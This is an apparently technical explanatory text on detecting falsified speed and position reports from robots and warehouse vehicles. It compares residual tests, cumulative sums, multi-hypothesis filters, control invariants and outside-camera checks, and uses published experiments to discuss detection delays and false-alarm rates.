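At each test k, the safety layer adds the size of the new residual to a running total S and subtracts a fixed bias b. S cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset the residuals from a later falsification. When S exceeds a threshold, the safety layer raises an alarm and resets S to zero. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) gives the test in this form. Murguia and Ruths accumulate the squared value z instead.

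The bias must exceed the average |r| in normal operation, or the total will climb until it causes a false alarm. For normally distributed errors, that average is about 0.8 σ_r, which is 0.048 m/s for the half-second window. Under the small falsification, the average |r| is 0.121 m/s. A bias of 0.08 m/s lies between the two. Honest reports then lower the total by 0.03 m/s per test on average, so it keeps returning to zero, while the small falsification raises it by 0.04 m/s per test.

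The total crosses the threshold of 0.4 m/s after ten or eleven tests. At ten tests a second, that takes about a second, plus part of the half second that the window needs to fill with false reports. The large falsification adds 0.67 m/s in a single test, so the total crosses the threshold at once. A hidden speed well below the bias never makes the total build up, so an intruder who knows the bias can avoid the alarm by keeping the hidden speed that low.

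In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) compared the two approaches in a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. They set both tests to a false-alarm probability of 1%. When they falsified the readings of an acidity sensor, both tests raised an alarm. When they made an acid pump stay on after commands to switch off while reporting that it was off, only the test with a memory raised an alarm. The plant had no robots, but the pump's false report is similar to a vehicle reporting a low speed while driving fast.

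Another way to keep a history is to add up the last few values of z. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, calculated thresholds for a process with three measured quantities and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Values in the sum | Threshold | Threshold per value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.81 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 21.03 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 179.58 | 3.6 |

In normal operation, each value averages 3. As the sum gets longer, random highs and lows even out and the threshold per value moves closer to 3, so a smaller lasting shift can exceed it. However, a long sum takes time to fill, and it still includes a brief disturbance until the last affected value has dropped out.

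Squaring a residual or taking its absolute value discards its sign, which is useful information when a falsification always hides speed. Random errors vary in sign, so they partly cancel when signed residuals are added, but a constant hidden speed does not. One of the tests that Porter and colleagues compared therefore averages the signed residuals, giving recent ones more weight. A safety layer that only needs to detect hidden speed could also use r instead of its absolute value in the cumulative sum.

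### Requiring several alarms

A wheel that hits a bump can produce one large residual even when the vehicle is not falsifying its reports. To avoid stopping for such events, the safety layer can wait until a certain number of tests within a short window exceed the threshold.

In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) used this rule on a small two-wheeled robot that drove at about 5 cm/s in a 3 by 4 m space. For sensor readings, they set the chi-square test to a false-alarm rate of 0.005 and required two alarms in a row. To check whether the wheels were following commands, they used a looser rate of 0.05 but required three alarms out of six. If the tests are independent, three alarms out of six at that rate happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, which makes the combined test fairly strict.

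The rule also delays detection. In most cases, the test value passed the threshold one control step after the attack began, and most of the remaining delay came from waiting for further alarms. The average delay was 0.35 seconds for sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds for attacks on the wheel commands. A rule that requires two alarms also misses any falsification that lasts for only one test.

Guo and colleagues chose these settings by trying many combinations on 20 runs, 11 of them with attacks. They report an average false-positive rate of 0.86% and a false-negative rate of 0.97% on the same runs, so the error rates would probably be higher on other runs. A warehouse would need to check the settings on a separate set of recordings.

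### False alarms per hour

The example safety layer runs ten tests a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per test produces 180 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds. If the tests are independent, requiring two consecutive tests to exceed the threshold lowers the rate to 0.005 × 0.005 per pair of tests, or 0.9 false alarms an hour.

| Alarm rule | Small falsification | False alarms if tests are independent |
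|---|---|---|
| One test, 0.5 s window | Caught in 21% of tests | 180 an hour |
| One test, 1 s window | Caught in 74% of tests | 180 an hour |
| Two in a row, 0.5 s window | Caught in 4% of pairs | 0.9 an hour |
| Two in a row, 1 s window | Caught in 55% of pairs | 0.9 an hour |
| Cumulative sum, 0.5 s window | Caught after a little over 1 s | One every few days |

All five rules catch the large falsification almost immediately. For the small one, requiring two alarms in a row works poorly with the half-second window because it removes most of the real alarms along with the false ones. The cumulative sum figure is approximate and depends more than the others on the assumption of independence.

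Urbina and colleagues recommend stating the average time between false alarms instead of the false alarm rate. A rate of 0.1% means 36 false alarms an hour at ten tests a second but only one in about 17 hours at one test a minute. The rate also doesn't reflect how rare real attacks are. Even 0.9 false alarms an hour adds up to almost 7,900 a year for one vehicle running around the clock. If nobody falsifies its reports during that year, every alarm is false, and staff may learn to ignore them. Each false alarm may also stop the vehicle unnecessarily.

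### Why overlapping windows break the calculation

At ten tests a second, each half-second window shares 0.4 seconds with the next, so an error in the shared part can affect both tests. After one false alarm, the chance of another on the next test is therefore much higher than 0.5%, and multiplying the two probabilities underestimates the chance of two in a row.

The overlap between tests depends on how the software calculates the camera speed. If it fits a straight line through six images, neighbouring windows have five of them in common, and the errors in their speeds have a correlation of 0.5 even if each image's error is independent. If it uses only the first and last image, neighbouring windows use different images. But they still share most of the averaged reports, and a reflection that shifts the marker for several images affects both speeds.

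If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.5, a second false alarm follows the first about 7.6% of the time, so two in a row occur about 14 times an hour instead of 0.9. The sums that Tunga and colleagues describe are even more closely related, since each shares all but one of its values with the next. In a sum of 50, one unusually large value can cause a long series of alarms, so requiring two in a row would remove very few of them.

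The overlap also affects how well the tests catch real falsifications. An error that hides the small falsification in one test tends to hide it in the next, so ten tests in one second do not give ten separate chances to catch it.

The safety layer can remove the overlap by starting each window one image after the previous one ends. At ten images a second, this leaves 6,000 tests an hour, and two failed tests in a row would cause a false alarm about once every seven hours. But two windows then take 1.1 seconds instead of 0.6.

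Separate windows do not remove errors that last longer than a window. For example, the 6.7% error from an uncorrected marker height adds 0.067 m/s to the camera speed at 1.0 m/s. This raises an honest vehicle's average |r| to about 0.075 m/s, barely below the cumulative sum's bias of 0.08 m/s. The sum then often climbs before it drops back, and false alarms become frequent.

Residuals from a prediction can also depend on one another even without overlap, because an error in the estimate carries over into the next prediction. Porter and colleagues point out that calculations that ignore this dependence give consistently wrong false-alarm rates. They instead simulated a system without attacks for a million steps, counted the alarms at many thresholds, and chose the threshold that gave the rate they wanted. At ten tests a second, a million steps would be about 28 hours of driving. The false-alarm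 rates in their comparison ranged from 1% to 30%, which would mean at least 360 alarms an hour for the example vehicle.

Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025), in *ViSTR-GP*, build the dependence into the test. They compare a robot arm's reported joint angles with angles estimated from an overhead camera. Using recordings of normal work cycles, they model how the differences, or residuals, vary over time and from joint to joint, then test each new image against that model. This suits an arm that repeats the same movements, but a warehouse vehicle takes different routes past different obstacles, so recordings of its normal operation have to cover far more situations.

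Recordings from the building capture reflections, worn wheels and timing errors that a simulation may leave out, but confirming a low false-alarm rate with them takes a long time. If false alarms occurred independently and averaged one a day, about 37% of days would still have none. It takes about three days without a false alarm to conclude with 95% confidence that the true average is no more than one a day.

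## Checking a robot's own sensors against one another

A ceiling camera may not cover every part of a building, but a robot carries its own sensors wherever it goes. These sensors all move with the same body, so their readings must be consistent with one another. Akowuah and Kong call this kind of requirement a physical invariant, a property that always holds because the robot's motion follows physical laws. The difference between two onboard readings is therefore also a residual, and the chi-square test and the cumulative sum apply to it in the same way.

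### Commands, wheel speeds and inertial readings

Motor commands predict where the vehicle should be next. Let v_L and v_R now be the commanded wheel speeds, T the time step, L the distance between the wheels and θ the heading. The prediction is

new x = old x + T · cos θ · (v_L + v_R) / 2

new y = old y + T · sin θ · (v_L + v_R) / 2

new heading = old heading + T · (v_R − v_L) / L

These are the odometry equations with commands in place of measured speeds. If a sensor reports a different position from the one calculated with these equations, either the wheels did not follow the commands or the sensor is wrong.

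The change in wheel speed over any interval should also equal the sum of the forward acceleration measured by the IMU over that time. If a spoofed wheel sensor makes the controller speed up from 0.25 to 1.0 m/s within one second, the IMU records a gain of 0.75 m/s while the wheel sensor shows the same speed at the end as at the start. An acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² would put the IMU's figure off by only 0.05 m/s in that second, so the mismatch is obvious.

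In the small falsification, the real speed rises by 0.12 m/s, from 0.28 to 0.40 m/s. This increase is more than twice the IMU's error over one second, but over ten seconds the error can reach 0.50 m/s and hide the increase. IMU readings do not distinguish one steady speed from another, so the safety layer can use them to detect a false speed only if it has tracked the change that led to it.

In a turn, the gyro gives a more direct check, because the turning rate it measures should equal (v_R − v_L) / L at every moment. Suppose falsified wheel readings are 70% of the true speed on both sides, and the vehicle drives at 0.40 m/s around a curve with a radius of 1 m. With wheels 0.5 m apart, the true wheel speeds are 0.3 and 0.5 m/s, and the readings are 0.21 and 0.35 m/s. After a quarter turn, the gyro has measured 90 degrees, but the wheel readings add up to only 63 degrees. This 27-degree gap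 is about three times the largest average difference that Mandve and Kant found between encoder and camera headings. The check does not work if the falsification subtracts the same amount from both wheel speeds, since their difference stays correct, and it cannot verify speed on a straight aisle.

A vehicle's motion also has physical limits. It can accelerate only so fast, and wheels that roll without slipping do not move it sideways. *Simple But Effective Redundant Odometry for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reinke, Chen and Stachniss, 2021) describes a system that uses such limits to filter motion estimates from a car's laser scanner and camera. The system ran several estimation methods at once and rejected any result that implied an acceleration above 6 m/s² or too much sideways motion. It then chose the remaining result that best aligned the latest laser scan with the earlier ones. In 10 of 11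 recorded drives, its position error was clearly smaller than that of any one method used alone. The system was meant to catch ordinary estimation failures, and the paper does not test it against attacks.

With ten measurements a second, a limit of 6 m/s² allows the speed to change by up to 0.6 m/s between measurements. The small falsification would pass in one step, and the large one would pass if the intruder spread it over two measurements. A slow warehouse vehicle could have a much tighter limit, but a gradual falsification would still pass. If every sensor-based estimate fails, the system of Reinke and colleagues assumes that the car is still moving as it did a moment ago. That keeps a car's navigation running, but a safety layer should not accept an old speed when the sensors contradict one another.

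### How wheel slip breaks the relations

Reinke and colleagues point out that their vehicle model holds only when the wheels don't slip. Suppose the example vehicle brakes from 0.30 m/s and its wheels lock. If it slows at 1 m/s², it slides for 0.3 seconds while the command and the wheel reading are both zero. A vehicle that hides its speed produces the same pattern. A wheel that spins without gripping makes the reading too high, so a safety layer that checks only for hidden speed can ignore this case.

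*Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) notes that a robot can behave abnormally quite often without failing, and slip is a common example. A slide usually ends within a fraction of a second, but a falsification has to last longer to be useful to an intruder. Requiring several alarms in a row therefore removes many false ones. The designer could also raise the threshold during hard braking, but an intruder could then hide a larger speed discrepancy at those moments.

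Another solution is a sensor that does not depend on the wheels. Reinke and colleagues cite the Mars Exploration Rovers, which switched between wheel, inertial and visual odometry. Visual odometry calculates a robot's motion from how the scene shifts between successive camera images. The rovers used it to compensate for unexpected wheel slip.

### Running several hypotheses in parallel

A sensor that gives false readings pulls a single Kalman filter's estimate towards those readings. The robot intrusion detection system (RIDS) that Guo and colleagues built in 2017 avoids this by running several filters at once. Each filter treats a different sensor as correct and tests the others against it.

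The robot used by Guo and colleagues had a wheel encoder, a laser scanner and a positioning system, so there were three hypotheses, each treating one sensor as correct. A complete set would have seven, because it would also include the cases in which two or all three sensors are correct. The team used the smaller set to save computing time, citing earlier work that found the smaller set could detect the same attacks. The complete set gives more accurate estimates when several sensors are correct, because a filter can then combine their readings.

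A reference sensor must be able to determine the robot's position and heading at each step. A compass gives only the heading, so the designer would have to pair it with another sensor. Wheel encoders can provide both if the filter starts from the previous position, and so can an IMU, at least for a short time. *Nonlinear Unknown Input and State Estimation Algorithm in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2018) derives the method in detail and uses a model car's IMU as one of three sensors. An IMU's errors add up quickly, so a hypothesis that relies on it alone would become unreliable within seconds on the example vehicle.

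### The four steps of the estimator

At each control step, every filter makes four calculations:

1. It predicts the position and heading from its last estimate and the planned commands, then compares the prediction with the reference sensor. It treats the difference as a sign that the wheels did not follow the commands, and estimates by how much each wheel speed was off.
2. It repeats the prediction with the corrected wheel speeds.
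3. It moves this prediction part of the way towards the reference reading, as an ordinary Kalman filter does.
4. It compares the other sensors with the result. The difference is its estimate of how far each of them is wrong.

The estimate in step 1 has the form

wheel-speed error = M · (reference reading − predicted reading)

A matrix G describes how an error in wheel speed changes the position and heading, and a matrix C describes how that change appears in the sensor reading. A third matrix, M, converts the change in the reading back into wheel speeds, so it must satisfy M · C · G = I, where I is the identity matrix. Many matrices satisfy this condition, and the method uses the one that gives the estimate the smallest variance, so less noisy readings get more weight.

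The published turning formula for the two-wheeled robot divides by half the distance between the wheels, while the standard formula divides by the full distance. This would double the predicted turning rate, so the published formula is worth checking against the standard one before reuse.

To choose a hypothesis, the system then calculates, for each one, how far the reference reading is from the prediction in step 2, and uses a bell curve to convert this difference into a likelihood. It multiplies the likelihood by the hypothesis's previous probability, then rescales the results so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The software never lets a probability fall to zero, so a rejected hypothesis can recover if the attack changes. It adopts the most probable hypothesis and applies the chi-square test to the estimates from that hypothesis's filter.

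The small falsification shows what this can and cannot resolve. Suppose the vehicle is at 10.000 m along an aisle. The command is 0.28 m/s, but the vehicle drives at 0.40 m/s, and the encoder shows 0.28 m/s. A laser scanner gives the correct position. After 0.1 seconds, without noise, two of the filters have these values:

| | Scanner assumed correct | Encoder assumed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Position predicted from the command | 10.028 m | 10.028 m |
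| Reference reading | 10.040 m | 10.028 m |
| Estimated wheel-speed error (step 1) | 0.12 m/s | 0 |
| Corrected prediction (step 2) | 10.040 m | 10.028 m |
| Final estimate (step 3) | 10.040 m | 10.028 m |
| Other sensor (step 4) | Encoder 12 mm behind | Scanner 12 mm ahead |

Both hypotheses fit their own reference perfectly. Either one leads to an alarm once the difference exceeds the noise, but this calculation doesn't show which is correct. Step 1 can treat any extra forward motion as the result of faster wheels. But no pair of wheel speeds can produce a sideways jump, so a filter that relies on the jumping sensor becomes less likely. Guo and colleagues concede that an intruder might choose false values that keep a wrong hypothesis as likely as the right one. They argue that the system would still raise an alarm if at least one sensor were correct, although it might misidentify what was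 false.

### The Khepera tests

Guo and colleagues used a Khepera III laboratory robot for their 20 test runs, and it followed the same path past three boxes each time. One of the three sensors was a Vicon motion-capture system, which tracks a robot's position with cameras installed around the room rather than on the robot. The robot also used the Vicon position to steer. The results therefore do not show how well the method would work with onboard sensors alone.

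Some attacks used malicious code in the software that processed a sensor's data or the wheel commands. Others were physical, such as jamming a wheel or cutting the laser scanner's cable.

| Attack | What the team changed | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Altered wheel commands | Left wheel about 0.04 m/s slower, right wheel faster by the same amount | 0.49 s |
| Jammed wheel | Left wheel stopped | 0.76 s |
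| Altered Vicon data | Position shifted by 7 cm | 0.30 s |
| False Vicon signal | Position shifted by 10 cm | 0.24 s |
| Altered encoder data | 100 steps added on the left wheel | 0.43 s |
| Disconnected scanner | All distances read zero | 0.23 s |
| Partly blocked scanner | Wrong distance to one wall | 0.55 s |
| Four combinations of two attacks | Changes like those above | 0.29 to 0.59 s |

The system detected all 11 attacks and identified the affected sensors or wheels, even when two of the three sensors were wrong. Its false-positive and false-negative rates were just under 1%, measured per time step rather than per attack. Many of these errors occurred just as an attack began or ended, while the system was waiting for further alarms. The run with the jammed wheel had the highest false-negative rate, 3.1%.

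The system also estimated the size of each falsification. For a position shift of 7 cm, its estimates averaged 6.9 cm. For the altered wheel commands, the averages were within 2% of the true change, but individual estimates typically varied by about a fifth. These estimates could help an engineer find the cause after the vehicle has stopped.

The longest delay was 0.76 seconds. In that time the robot, moving at about 0.05 m/s, would have travelled less than 4 cm, while the example vehicle would travel 76 cm at 1.0 m/s. Guo and colleagues expect shorter delays on faster robots, whose controllers repeat their calculations more often, but they did not test this on the Khepera.

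Several of the attacks were also large for such a slow robot. The altered commands almost stopped one wheel and nearly doubled the speed of the other. The system missed position shifts below 2 cm and speed changes below about 0.006 m/s, which is an eighth of the robot's speed.

The robot's start and goal lay on a line along the room's y-axis, and every false Vicon position was shifted along the x-axis, so the shifts were mostly sideways. This is the easy case for the likelihood calculation. The encoder attacks are better evidence, because faster wheels could in principle explain the false readings, and the system correctly identified the encoder in all three runs that included an encoder attack. No run had a position sensor whose reports fell steadily further behind the robot along its direction of travel, as they would if a vehicle were hiding its speed.

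A published version, *RoboADS* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2018), later extended the tests to a second type of mobile robot. Neither version distinguishes an attack from an ordinary fault with the same effect. This is acceptable for a safety layer if the vehicle must stop in either case.

### Control invariants and SAVIOR

The filters in RIDS start from the motor commands. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, included the controller in the model as well. According to the paper's abstract, the model combines the vehicle's physical properties, its control algorithm and the laws of physics. The result, which the team calls a control invariant, has a standard form:

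next state = A · current state + B · input

The state contains quantities such as speed and heading, and the matrices A and B contain constants for that type of vehicle. The team inserted the calculation into the vehicle's control program. In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles with Control Invariants*, Usama (2018) describes how the added code regularly compares the observed state with the expected one and raises an alarm if the differences accumulate past a threshold within a set time window.

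Choi and colleagues applied the method to eleven vehicles, including four-rotor and six-rotor drones and a ground rover. It detected false sensor data, altered motor signals and altered control parameters, and it needed very little computing time.

For the example vehicle, the model's constants would depend on the load, since a vehicle full of bins accelerates more slowly than an empty one with the same motor power. A model fitted to the empty vehicle would therefore produce residuals whenever the loaded one speeds up.

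If a spoofed wheel sensor reports a quarter of the true speed, the controller soon speeds the vehicle up until the reading returns to the target of 0.25 m/s. The vehicle is then driving at 1.0 m/s, but the wheel reading looks normal. A model that predicts only this reading can therefore detect the spoofing only during the brief drop. Detecting it afterward requires adding a second sensor, such as the IMU, to the model's state.

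*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) presents a security architecture built around physical invariants, which was tested on two widely used open-source controllers for aerial and ground vehicles. These tests make it more likely that the approach can be added to existing robots, though warehouse vehicles often run their maker's own software.

A model of the vehicle can also help after an alarm. A warehouse vehicle can usually stop when its sensors disagree, but a drone cannot simply switch off its motors in the air. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) report in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* that their software kept vehicles from crashing during attacks on several sensors. They tested it on six vehicle systems, including a real four-rotor drone and a rover.

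### Comparing odometry with the view ahead

A camera on the robot provides a check that does not depend on the wheels or a model of the motors. Xu, Deng and Zhang presented such a detector in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* at the 2025 robotics conference ICRA. Software picks out distinctive points in the camera images, such as corners, and calculates their positions in space from several successive images. It then uses the robot's own estimate of its motion to predict where each point should appear in the next image. If the estimate is false, the average distance between the predicted and observed points rises.

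One simulated attack falsified a single coordinate of the vehicle's position for ten images. The image error rose to 132, above the alarm threshold of 40. A false position does not always increase the image error, so the detector also checks for large jumps in position while that error is normal.

Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 99.5% and a detection time below 0.1 seconds. Both figures come from a simulated car and combine results from attacks on its motion and position data with results from attacks that hid obstacles or changed their labels. The researchers ran each attack ten times in each setting. In fog, the success rate was zero because the software could not find reliable points or objects. False alarms occurred on simulated motorways, where higher speed left fewer stable points to compare.

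The team also tested a real ground vehicle, but only with printed patterns that hid an obstacle or made the software misidentify a stop sign. The evidence that the detector catches falsified motion data therefore comes only from simulation.

A further weakness for the example vehicle is that the method calculates the positions of the points from the robot's own estimates of its motion. If those estimates have shown 70% of the true distance since the vehicle started, the points also appear at 70% of their true distance, and the predictions still match the images. The detector could detect the scaling if it began later, but not if it was there from the start. A measured distance would reveal it. One of Reinke and colleagues' estimation methods takes the direction of motion from the camera and the distance moved from the laser scanner, because two images from one camera cannot provide that distance.

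### When one controller handles every sensor

All of these checks work only if an intruder cannot change every value they compare. An altered controller on the example vehicle could simulate driving the same route at 0.25 m/s and send the simulated encoder and IMU readings to the safety layer. An intruder can use the same equations as the safety layer to calculate readings that pass. Faking camera or laser scanner data takes more work because the data must match the surroundings, but a recording from an earlier trip might be good enough.

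Guo and colleagues respond with a design that runs each sensor's software in isolation, so taking over one sensor does not give an intruder access to the next. They point out that a modern car already has more than 100 control units, and that an intruder would need to find a different weakness for each type of sensor and falsify all the sensors' readings at the same time. In 2017, they knew of no attack that had done this.

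This makes a complete falsification harder, but how much harder depends on how well the separation works. The Khepera tests used malicious code planted in the software for individual sensors, and did not examine whether an intruder could get from one sensor's software to another's. Putting the parts on separate computers is not enough if those computers trust each other, as they did in the industrial arm that Quarta and colleagues examined.

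The planner is the other weak point. In RIDS, it issues the motor commands and runs the detector, and Guo and colleagues assume that nobody can alter it. They reason that planners typically have little code, which developers can test thoroughly and run on a separate chip. A planner that also handles maps, routes and fleet messages would be harder to protect.

The other designs have the same problem. An intruder who can rewrite the control program can also remove a control invariant check, which is why Choi and colleagues present theirs as a defence against external, physical attacks. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, the attacker redirected the position and obstacle data but left the camera images intact, and the detector ran in the same software container as the driving program.

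Adding sensors does not solve this if they all feed the same controller. Combining them can itself be a weakness. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues list the fragility of combining different kinds of sensor data among the overlooked problems in robot safety.

It is more reliable to connect at least one sensor directly to the safety layer, bypassing the controller. An IMU connected this way would record the acceleration to 1.0 m/s, but not a steady speed. An encoder on an unpowered wheel would measure the steady speed too, and the motors could not spin that wheel directly. Altered controller software could not change the encoder's readings, so an intruder would have to tamper with the wheel, the sensor or the safety layer.

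## Comparing a robot's report with an outside observation

An encoder on an unpowered wheel still rides on the vehicle and measures only what that wheel does. A ceiling camera measures the vehicle itself, from a place that the vehicle's software does not control. The argument for using one has three parts:

1. The observer can see the robot's real motion.
2. The robot's controller cannot change what the observer records.
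3. A false report therefore leaves a difference between report and observation that an intruder cannot remove.

A subtraction shows why the difference remains. Suppose the vehicle drives at speed v and reports v − d, so that d is the hidden speed. The camera measures v + e, where e is its error. Leaving out the ordinary error of the report, the residual is

r = (v + e) − (v − d) = d + e

The hidden speed appears in full in the residual d, whether the intruder replays a recording, scales the true value down or invents a number. The intruder can make d zero only by reporting the true speed, which causes the safety layer to brake, or by driving at the reported speed, which means the vehicle is no longer speeding.

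### What the argument requires

Even with the robot in the picture, a camera can check a report only if it can measure the reported quantity, with nothing in the way, at the moment the report describes. A camera above an arm may not detect the last joint turning a round tool, because the outline stays the same. While the arm stood still, a camera check would also have missed the false "motors off" display that Quarta and colleagues produced.

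A camera stops being an independent check if its images pass through a server that the intruder controls, or if the comparison runs on the robot. Calibration can also remove this independence. Suppose an installer drives the robot around and uses its reported positions to convert pixels to metres. If the robot already reports only 70% of the distance it travels, the camera will measure 70% as well, and the two will agree. Calibrating with floor points measured by hand avoids this. An intruder who gets into the camera system can falsify its data directly, and agreement between the two is then no longer evidence that the robot's report is correct.

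Even if both conditions hold, the residual must still exceed the threshold, which is 0.097 m/s for the example vehicle's one-second window. An outside camera whose data has not been falsified therefore limits how much speed the vehicle can hide, but does not reduce it to zero.

### From video to joint angles

In *ViSTR-GP*, Aftabi's team tested this argument on an industrial arm. On a laboratory assembly line at the University of South Carolina, a six-jointed Yaskawa arm assembled and dismantled a four-part model rocket. An overhead camera filmed the arm while a server on the laboratory network collected the joint angles that the encoders reported. The team recorded ten normal cycles, each lasting about 634 video frames, or 21 seconds at 30 frames per second.

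The software first separates the arm from the background. A person clicks on the arm in the first frame, and a tracking program marks the arm's pixels in all later frames. This produces a mask, a grid of 480 rows and 640 columns that shows the arm's outline. The arm starts every cycle in the same pose, so the team could reuse the first mask without further clicks.

A formula then converts the mask X into six joint angles:

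angles = B_h · X · B_w

B_w contains one weight for each of the 640 columns and reduces every row of the mask to a single number. B_h contains 480 weights for each joint and combines the row numbers into that joint's angle. Together they have 3,520 weights. A formula with a separate weight for every pixel and joint pair would have more than 1.8 million, far too many to determine from 6,340 frames. The team chose the weights that brought the calculated angles closest to the encoder reports in the ten normal cycles.

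This step relies on the robot's own reports, so the controller must report accurately during those cycles. If the controller had already been adding a constant 2 degrees to one joint, the formula would include the same offset.

The residual is the reported angle minus the calculated one. Part of it repeats from cycle to cycle, because the arm passes through the same poses and the formula makes similar errors in them. The team therefore averaged the ten residuals at each frame. They modeled the remaining variation with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which residuals close together in time tend to be similar. For each new frame, the model gives an expected residual and an uncertainty. The test value, a six-joint version of z, is the squared distance from the expected residual, scaled by that uncertainty.

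### The replay tests

To create attacks, the team reprogrammed the arm to move its gripper 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 cm lower than normal. The detector received video of the altered movement together with joint angles recorded in a normal cycle. The team ran each deviation three times, with one clean cycle followed by three attacked ones in each run. The smallest deviation was hard to see in the video, but it equaled the rocket parts' 2 mm tolerance.

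The team compared its detector with three variants. One replaced the formula with a small neural network that estimated the angles from the same masks. Another replaced the frame-by-frame residual model with a fixed one that used the same average and spread throughout the cycle. The third made both changes. *ViSTR-GP* reports that its detector raised alarms earlier and more often than every variant at each of the four deviations, with the clearest advantage at 0.5 and 0.2 cm. The variant that kept the formula but used the fixed residual model came second overall.

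| Angle estimate | Residual model | Typical angle error | Average test value on normal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (ViSTR-GP) | Frame by frame | 2.79° | 18.0 |
| Formula | Fixed | 2.79° | 6.0 |
| Neural network | Frame by frame | 6.19° | 9.8 |
| Neural network | Fixed | 6.19° | 6.0 |

The angle errors are root-mean-square values over all six joints. The team calculated them on the same normal cycles it used to fit the formula, so the error on new cycles may be larger. The last column follows from the paper's figures for how well each residual model fits, and it matters for the false-alarm rate.

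### How an error of degrees can reveal 2 mm

A 2 mm shift at the end of a 0.7 m arm corresponds to a turn of only about 0.16 degrees at the base. The formula's typical error is 17 times as large, but the detector can allow for an error that is constant from cycle to cycle. Suppose that at frame 300 the calculated angle is on average 3 degrees too low in normal cycles, with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees. The expected residual is then 3 degrees, and a residual of 3.16 degrees is more than three standard deviations away from it. Detection is limited by the variation between cycles at the same point, which can be small on a robot that repeats its movements accurately.

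The fixed model cannot use this regularity, so it treats the repeated errors as random, which widens its uncertainty. Based on the published figures, the frame-by-frame model's uncertainty is about 2.8 times narrower on average across the six dimensions.

Timing could also contribute to the alarms. If a joint turns at 30 degrees per second, a shift of one frame between the video and the replayed angles produces a residual of 1 degree, six times the effect of the 2 mm shift. An altered movement may also take slightly more or less time than the normal one. The team lowered the gripper's final position, yet the alarms began almost immediately after the attack started, so a timing effect is worth ruling out. A control run could test for one by pairing video of one normal cycle with the angles from another. If that run also raised frequent alarms, the detector would be responding to the replay's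 timing as well as to the lower gripper. The team compared its detector with other detectors, but not with such a control.

### Were the thresholds tested on separate cycles?

The team aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per frame. This still means about three false alarms in every normal cycle, or 540 an hour, which is too many for a factory to stop the arm at each one. A cumulative sum, which the team did not use, would reduce the number, and the team suggests it could also shorten the detection delay.

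It is uncertain whether the detector would keep its false-alarm rate at 0.5% on new cycles. The team set the thresholds on the same ten normal cycles that the paper describes for fitting and validation. Each attack run began with a clean cycle, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for those clean cycles.

Reusing the cycles makes the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. Each cycle helps set the average residual, so it lies closer to that average than a new cycle would. With ten cycles, the variance around the average is 0.9 times the true variance for the old cycles and 1.1 times for a new one. If the errors follow the bell curve and the threshold gives exactly 0.5% on the old cycles, a new cycle would exceed it in about 1.9% of frames, which means twelve false alarms per cycle instead of three.

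The test values in the table point to a further problem. For six joints, the test value should average 6 on normal data. It can be worked out from two published numbers, the negative log-likelihood (a measure of fit) and the log-volume (a measure of the model's uncertainty):

average test value = 2 · (negative log-likelihood − log-volume − 3 · ln 2π)

For the two fixed models this gives 6.0, as it should. For ViSTR-GP it gives 2 · (4.67 + 9.85 − 5.51), or about 18. The model therefore predicts much less variation than the normal cycles contain. The standard chi-square threshold for six joints at 0.5% is 18.5, barely above that average. Using it would probably cause far more false alarms than intended. The paper says in one place that the threshold comes from the chi-square distribution, and in another that the team adjusted it for each method until 0.5% of normal frames exceeded it. Only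 the adjusted threshold is consistent with the stated false-alarm rate.

None of this contradicts the basic argument, and the 5 cm deviation should still be easy to detect. The evidence for detecting a 0.2 cm deviation is weaker because it comes from nine attacked cycles of one task on one arm, with no separate measurement of false alarms. *ViSTR-GP* also notes that the method needs recalibration if the camera moves, and that objects in front of the arm make the angle estimates less accurate.

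### What changes for a free-moving vehicle

A warehouse vehicle has no fixed cycle, so the safety layer cannot look up the expected residual by frame number. But many camera errors depend on location, so an installer could average the residuals for each square metre of floor and each direction of travel. For an aisle 40 m long and 3 m wide, ten passes in each direction along three lanes add up to 2.4 km, or a little over two hours of driving at 0.3 m/s. Moving the camera would make the averages useless, and new lighting or a new type of vehicle might do the same.

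In other ways the vehicle is easier to check than the arm. The homography gives its floor position directly from measured points, so the safety layer doesn't have to learn the conversion from the robot's own reports. If the vehicle misreports its speed, its position error also keeps growing, while the error of an arm that works 2 mm too low stays constant.

### Intel's application for a position alarm

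*Enhanced Robot Safety Perception and Integrity Monitoring*, a US patent application that Intel filed in December 2021, includes a check of this kind. A processor finds the robot in images from a fixed camera, converts its place in the image to floor coordinates and compares the result with the position that the robot reports. It raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold. If the images are slightly older than the report, the processor extends the observed path to the time of the report. For a vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s² during a gap of 0.2 seconds, the extended position is off by 2 cm.

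The alarm message can request a calibration or a new measurement, or report a fault in the image processing, the motor, the motion control or the communication link. The list does not include falsified reports, though the comparison would work the same way for them.

The application does not specify a threshold. Suppose the camera is accurate to 2 cm and an unfalsified position report to 3 cm. The residual then has a standard deviation of 3.6 cm, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% requires a threshold of about 10 cm. However, the position estimate of Bultmann and colleagues' robot was soon off by 20 to 30 cm without any falsification. Tolerating such errors might require a threshold of 40 cm.

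| Threshold | Large falsification (0.75 m/s) | Small falsification (0.12 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.13 s | 0.8 s |
| 40 cm | 0.53 s | 3.3 s |

The times apply only if the reported position was correct when the falsification began, and they do not account for random errors. The vehicle travels 1.3 m in 3.3 seconds at 0.40 m/s.

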